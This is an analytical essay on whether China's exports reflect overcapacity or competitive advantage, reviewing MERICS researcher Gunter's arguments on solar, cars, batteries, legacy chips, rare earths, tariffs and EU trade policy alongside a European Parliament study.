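Beijing replies that its exports are "just the manifestation of competitive advantages". Rising exports could reflect either competitive advantage or overcapacity, so profits and prices are a better way to tell the two apart. A company with a real advantage should make money abroad, while one that is getting rid of surplus goods will accept low prices or losses.

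By that test, MERICS has a good case in solar panels. Goreichy and Gunter point out that Chinese manufacturers made losses in 2024 and 2025 despite record exports. Cars fit Beijing's explanation better. Mayr and colleagues found no sign of dumping in Europe, where Chinese electric cars sell for considerably more than at home. Chinese electric car factories ran at 58 percent of capacity in 2024, close to the European figure of 61 percent. Mayr and colleagues also credit Chinese carmakers and battery firms with technological leadership, which they built with state support but also through their own research and three decades of battery production.

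Batteries are a clearer case of overcapacity. In 2024 China could make almost three times as many cells as all the world's electric vehicles needed, and its cell factories ran at less than a third of capacity.

Warwick Powell, an Australian academic writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in May 2026, rejects the diagnosis altogether. He argues that old factories are still running while new, more productive ones start up, so the price wars will ease as the old ones close. He cites a 15.5 percent rise in industrial profits in early 2026 and a return to rising producer prices. MERICS attributes the price rise mainly to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and shortages of chips for AI, and the profit growth to exports and AI-related industries. If Powell is right, the share of loss-making firms should fall, but the Monitor still showed a record share in October.

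Even real overcapacity doesn't harm everyone. Cheap steel hurt European steelmakers but helped the manufacturers who bought it. MERICS classes most Chinese exports to the EU as benign because they don't compete with European production or threaten security. Its researchers worry about a smaller group that includes electric cars, chemicals, steel and green energy equipment. They argue that cheap imports of these goods can harm Europe later if it loses an industry it needs for defence or energy.

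In the February comment, Goreichy and Gunter answer the objection that Germany and Japan also grew through exports. They reply that unprofitable factories close in market economies but survive in China on state-directed credit. South Korea is harder to distinguish from China because, as Mayr and colleagues describe, its government deliberately licensed more producers than the country needed, to make them compete abroad. The policy helped build strong industries, but the overcapacity contributed to the financial crisis of 1997.

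In the comment, MERICS reports that the EU is losing up to 500 manufacturing jobs a day, or roughly 180,000 a year. It says Chinese exports contributed to these losses but does not estimate their share.

### Inventories or exports

In their study for the European Parliament, Mayr and colleagues test 14 Chinese industries for overcapacity. For each one, they subtract the annual growth of domestic sales, adjusted for prices, from that of long-term assets such as factories and machines. They call the gap overcapacity only if it lasts at least five years and companies keep producing anyway.

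Ten of the 14 industries met this definition, which broadly supports the MERICS assessment. The car industry did not, because domestic sales had recently grown faster than carmakers' assets, but the study still rates the industry as at risk. The study also found no current overcapacity in older types of chip, where MERICS saw a problem emerging.

The two accounts differ most on where the surplus goes. MERICS emphasises exports, whereas Mayr and colleagues found that companies mainly stored the goods. Stocks were high relative to sales in eleven industries, while the share of output sold abroad had risen in only six.

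As the study acknowledges, exports can grow a lot even when their share of output is stable, because output itself is growing. Between 2020 and 2024, revenue in the 14 industries rose by 29 percent and their exports by 31 percent. Inventories may also only delay the pressure on other countries, since stored goods can be exported later. In the first half of 2026, stocks surged even though exports were booming, and MERICS expects companies to cut export prices further to clear them.

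The study challenges MERICS more strongly on the role of the state. Its data could not show how far government support causes overcapacity. State-owned enterprises are also prominent in non-ferrous metals and in rail and other transport equipment, the two industries with the fewest signs of overcapacity. This counts against MERICS's use of a large state presence, at least on its own, as a warning sign.

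Gunter and his co-authors call overcapacity "a feature, not a bug" of Xi's economic policy. Gunter used the same phrase in an interview in Global Neighbours' *How Do the West's Concerns About China's Overcapacity Stack Up?* Mayr and colleagues think Beijing dislikes the result. Chinese officials call it "involution", meaning competition in which companies put in ever more effort for no better return. According to an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, local governments fund similar factories, price wars use up research money, and officials then delay bankruptcies. MERICS gives a similar explanation.

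Both views can be right if Xi's system keeps producing a surplus that he doesn't want. But MERICS also advised Europe in 2025 not to plan on Beijing fighting overcapacity, "even for its own reasons", and Beijing has since begun to fight it. It has banned some sales below cost, tightened control of local investment and ended tax refunds on solar exports from April 2026. Refunds on battery exports are due to end in January 2027. Goreichy and Gunter doubt this will be enough while households spend so little and companies can still sell the surplus abroad. In late 2025, production of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, fell by almost 30 percent and its price rose by about 9 percent. The Monitor's October figures show no comparable recovery across industry as a whole.

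## Chips, tariffs and advice to Europe

Gunter bases his advice to Europe on the view that Beijing won't change its economic model to suit other countries. He gives this advice in MERICS reports and podcasts, press interviews and magazine essays, mostly with co-authors, though a press interview of April 2025 and an essay of March 2026 are his alone. He mainly addresses governments, because he doubts that companies that have to make a profit can outlast competitors that don't have to.

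### Legacy chips

Legacy chips are older semiconductor designs, typically made with processes of 28 nanometres or more (newer chips have smaller numbers). They regulate power, read sensors and control simple functions in cars, machinery, energy systems and weapons. Governments worried about advanced chips instead for most of the past decade, according to *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (Chin, 2025).

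In *Beyond overcapacity*, Gunter and colleagues cite a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that China will have 39 percent of the world's capacity for these chips by 2027. China's main state chip fund put about 40 billion dollars into the industry between 2014 and 2023. Chinese companies kept building factories through the 2023 downturn, when even TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, delayed some plans.

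Foreign restrictions gave these factories more customers. After Washington blacklisted Huawei, other Chinese companies saw that they could lose their suppliers too. Such a manufacturer may choose a Chinese chip even at a higher price, because a halted assembly line would cost far more than the difference. Xiaomi, which was not under sanctions, launched a $1.45 billion chip fund. The American export controls of 2022 covered only chips of about 16 nanometres and below, so Chinese companies could still expand production of older ones.

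Western makers of car chips sell up to 30 percent of their products in China, so they are the first to lose business. Gunter and his co-authors expect Chinese carmakers to switch chip suppliers sooner for power windows and climate control than for brakes and airbags, where testing takes much longer.

The surplus will reach Europe mainly inside finished goods, because Chinese chipmakers serve local customers first. A European tariff on chips doesn't affect a subsidised chip that is put into a car in China. The chip makes the car slightly cheaper, which gives European competitors a reason to buy the same chips. The paper therefore calls for protection that also covers goods containing subsidised chips. It doesn't explain how customs officers would work out which chips are in a car and how much subsidy each one received.

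The size of the surplus is uncertain. In the paper's summary, future supply far exceeds Chinese demand, but in its case study, China's increasingly digital factories could absorb the extra chips for a while. Mayr and colleagues list semiconductors among the overcapacities now emerging.

The next big disruption in this market was a shortage. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Chinese countermeasures then threatened to stop car production, according to *When the chips are down*, a policy alert from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The episode supports the MERICS authors' argument that Europe needs its own production for security, but it doesn't test their forecast of a glut. Gunter does not appear to have commented publicly on Nexperia.

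### Acting alone first

*Beyond overcapacity* has different advice for each of the four products it studies.

| Product | Advice to the EU |
|---|---|
| Steel | Forceful tariffs and quotas, with public support to rebuild and modernise European production |
| Electric cars | Conditions on Chinese factories in Europe, such as using local suppliers, and checks on the security of connected cars |
| Legacy chips | Support for European makers, and protection against subsidised chips and the goods that contain them |
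| Electrolysers | Quotas that let in cheap Chinese equipment but reserve a minority of demand for local production |

The paper also recommends restricting Chinese participation in EU research programmes and some outflows of critical technology, so that China doesn't commercialise European inventions before Europe does.

Ideally, the EU would do all this with partners. If the EU alone puts tariffs on subsidised Chinese machines, a European manufacturer is safer at home but still loses sales in Brazil, and its Chinese competitor keeps the sales volume that allows it to charge low prices. If Brazil and other countries join in, the European manufacturer gets a larger market with less distortion, while the Chinese one loses volume. Beijing would also have to retaliate against several governments at once.

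But such coalitions are rare and China resists them, so Gunter and colleagues want the EU to put its own tools in place first. They think this would build trust and encourage countries that are more cautious. Several overlapping groups could follow, each covering some of the products.

Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, objects to this order of events for export controls, arguing that unilateral measures leave allies to deal with the consequences alone. Tariffs can have a similar effect, because goods that one country keeps out may go to its partners instead. The EU was already worried about this in spring 2025, when the United States raised its tariffs on China.

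### The tariff war and the Indonesian exchange

In the first quarter of 2025, China's exports to the US fell, but its exports to Southeast Asia and the EU rose by more. In *China's overcapacity and the EU*, Goreichy, Gunter and Stec thought it was too early to measure the effect of the new tariffs. They expected some goods to be diverted to Europe and to do the most harm in industries where Europe is strong, such as machinery. They saw little chance of European companies replacing Chinese ones in the American market. The suppliers that filled the gap after the 2018 tariffs were mostly South and Southeast Asian.

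In an interview on 6 April 2025, published as Table.Media's *Trade* (2025), Gunter said that most European companies in China produce for China or the region, so American tariffs affect them less than they affect European companies whose US factories import parts from China, Mexico or Canada. He thought China had prepared well on the supply side, by cutting its dependence on Western technology, but had found no replacement for American middle-class consumers, because people in most Belt and Road countries can't afford enough Chinese goods. In his view, letting the renminbi fall would make exports cheaper, but it would anger almost all of China's trading partners and invite further American tariffs.

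He also called China's retaliation restrained, because Beijing had held back many of its tools. The dispute escalated within days, and by the time Gunter discussed it on the MERICS podcast, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent.

He recommended that Europe respond quickly to Chinese exports, possibly with higher tariffs. In the longer term, he wanted the EU to sign more trade agreements, even imperfect ones, opening its market to Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Middle East in exchange for better access for its own exports.

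Gunter's example was Indonesia, which protects its textile industry from Chinese imports but lets in Chinese electric cars because, he said, it has no car industry of its own to protect. The EU does the reverse. Under his proposal, the EU would act against Chinese textiles, which would help Indonesian exporters, and Indonesia would act against Chinese electric cars, which would help European car exporters.

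The gains might be uneven. If a Chinese shirt costs a European shop 5 euros and an Indonesian one costs 5.50, a 20 percent duty would raise the Chinese price to 6 euros. The shop would switch to the Indonesian shirt and pay 50 cents more than before. If a Chinese electric car costs 20,000 euros in Indonesia and a European one costs 35,000, the same duty would raise the Chinese price to 24,000 euros, and the European car would still be 11,000 euros more expensive. Gunter said in the interview that electric cars were unaffordable for many buyers in countries such as Indonesia. Japanese carmakers, which already assemble cars there, might gain more than European ones.

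The EU would also need a legal basis, because to impose duties on subsidised or dumped goods it has to show that they harm producers in the EU. Harm to Indonesian textile makers wouldn't count. Gunter admitted that such arrangements may look messy.

### Rare earths and other export controls

In the same interview, Gunter played down China's new controls on rare earths. He expected short-term disruption that the US could solve with subsidies or its own refineries, and thought the West would have a serious problem only if China used its controls fully at a better moment. That moment came soon, and by June European car suppliers were reporting that production lines had shut down.

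By September, his view was much less relaxed. In the comment *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, he and a colleague argue that Europe can't rely on the market to solve the problem (Arcesati and Gunter, 2025). The controls had helped push Washington into negotiations. Beijing had also tried to use them to make the EU drop its tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but the EU refused. Companies told MERICS that supplies had since improved, but China seemed to approve only enough for current production, which prevented stockpiling. Arms makers had more trouble getting licences.

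The licensing system also discourages competitors. Suppose a European refinery needs 100 euros a kilogram to cover its costs. While China restricts exports, the price may be 130 euros and the refinery looks profitable. If Beijing then issues more licences, the price may drop to 60 euros and the refinery closes. Investors know this could happen, so they may never build the refinery.

Arcesati and Gunter propose three remedies. Governments could subsidise sources outside China, require companies to buy a fixed share from them, or promise to buy their output at a set price, as Washington has done for the Mountain Pass mine in California. In the example, a guaranteed price of 100 euros a kilogram would keep the refinery open, but taxpayers would pay 40 euros a kilogram above the market price. Arcesati and Gunter accept that their remedies cost money and say inaction would cost far more, but they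 give no figures for either.

Gunter has published little on controls over advanced chips. The September comment mentions only in passing that Washington loosened its limits on Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Colleagues at MERICS cover the subject more closely. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* quotes the analyst Wendy Chang, and Arcesati is the sole author of *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, on how the EU should answer Chinese export controls.

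Gunter comes closest to discussing the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines in his essay for *Dealing with a Two-Faced China* (Godement, Poita and Gunter, 2026), an issue of Institut Montaigne's quarterly. Jian Junbo, a scholar of EU-China relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, had argued that Europe adds to its own trade deficit by blocking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Gunter calls this technically true but replies that China itself shuts out many European goods, for example by favouring local medical devices in public purchasing. He doesn't say whether the Dutch should tighten or relax their controls.

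### "Mutual embedding"

Jian also wanted China and Europe to move from interdependence to "mutual embedding", with more Chinese parts in European products and more Chinese factories in Europe. In his essay, Gunter calls this foolish for two reasons. Beijing can quickly use a dependency against Europe, while 27 democracies need a long time to agree on a response. The balance of dependence is also moving in China's favour. China still needs Dutch lithography machines, German machine tools, French measuring equipment and European aircraft parts, but he says the list was much longer ten years ago and will probably be shorter in another ten. He warns that without decisive action, Europe could become an "appendage" to Chinese industry.

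He concedes more to Jian on prices, agreeing that most recent exports, including solar panels, aren't being dumped. But a subsidy can distort a market even when the exporter makes a good profit there. Gunter cites estimates that China's subsidies, excluding research support, are worth about 1.59 percent of GDP, compared with 0.31 percent in Germany and 0.08 percent in France.

His doubts about Chinese investment are stronger here than in *Beyond overcapacity*, which would accept Chinese factories if they used enough local suppliers. In the essay he questions whether Europe should try to rebuild its industry with investment from the country driving its decline. He doesn't call for full decoupling, and thinks much of the present trade suits Europe well.

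### Retaliation, prices and division

In *Shockwaves Made in China* (*Internationale Politik Quarterly*, October 2025), Gunter and MERICS director Mikko Huotari set out three choices for Europe and the drawbacks of each. Europe could stay open and hope that its companies adapt, but it might lose whole industries first. It could protect and subsidise its industries heavily, which would raise costs and invite retaliation, including through rare earths. Or it could defend the market where distortions are clearest, support the industries it can't do without, and sign trade agreements faster. Gunter and Huotari think this last course would probably end in half-measures because EU members don't agree.

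They don't formally choose, but their proposals fit the last course best. They want time-limited support for industry, public purchasing that gives new products their first customers, and a more complete single market. They also want state support to be evidence-based and regularly evaluated, but warn that carefully calibrated measures will come too late. It will be hard for the EU to meet these standards and still act in time. More than a year after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported on EU competitiveness, the EU had acted on only 11 percent of his recommendations.

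Retaliation is the most serious objection, because the EU can impose a tariff within months but new mines and refineries take years, and its industry would be exposed in between. Caixin's *Beijing’s Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier* (2026) reported that the European Chamber was still warning in April 2026 that rare earth controls could disrupt supply chains. Gunter answers that waiting makes Europe weaker, since China needs fewer European products each year. That is a good reason to start on alternative supplies at once, but a weaker one for imposing broad tariffs before those supplies exist.

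Tariffs also have to be high enough to work. Gunter and Huotari report that Chinese electric car companies have regained their EU market share despite the 2024 duties. Since these companies charge much more in Europe than at home, they can absorb part of a duty and still sell at a profit. A duty high enough to stop them would raise prices for European drivers. In his introduction to *Dealing with a Two-Faced China*, the issue containing Gunter's essay, François Godement observes that Europeans worry about losing industry but increasingly buy Chinese products because they are cheap. Gunter and his co-authors don't estimate what their advice would cost households.

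The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington cites a commentary in China's state-run *China Daily* that blames Europe's troubles on high energy costs and burdensome regulation. Gunter partly agrees, accepting that European companies have invested too little in their own strengths, but he thinks this explanation leaves out the scale of Chinese state support.

EU members also have different interests. Godement finds that southern European countries, and countries with less industry, are more open to China. Gunter and Huotari describe France as more willing to use state support and Germany as more cautious, though increasingly alarmed about its machinery and car industries. German carmakers opposed the EU's duties on Chinese electric cars. In 2026 the Centre for European Reform still found Germany hesitant and EU measures too slow and too narrow, while China's trade surplus with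 the EU was growing by about 30 percent a year.
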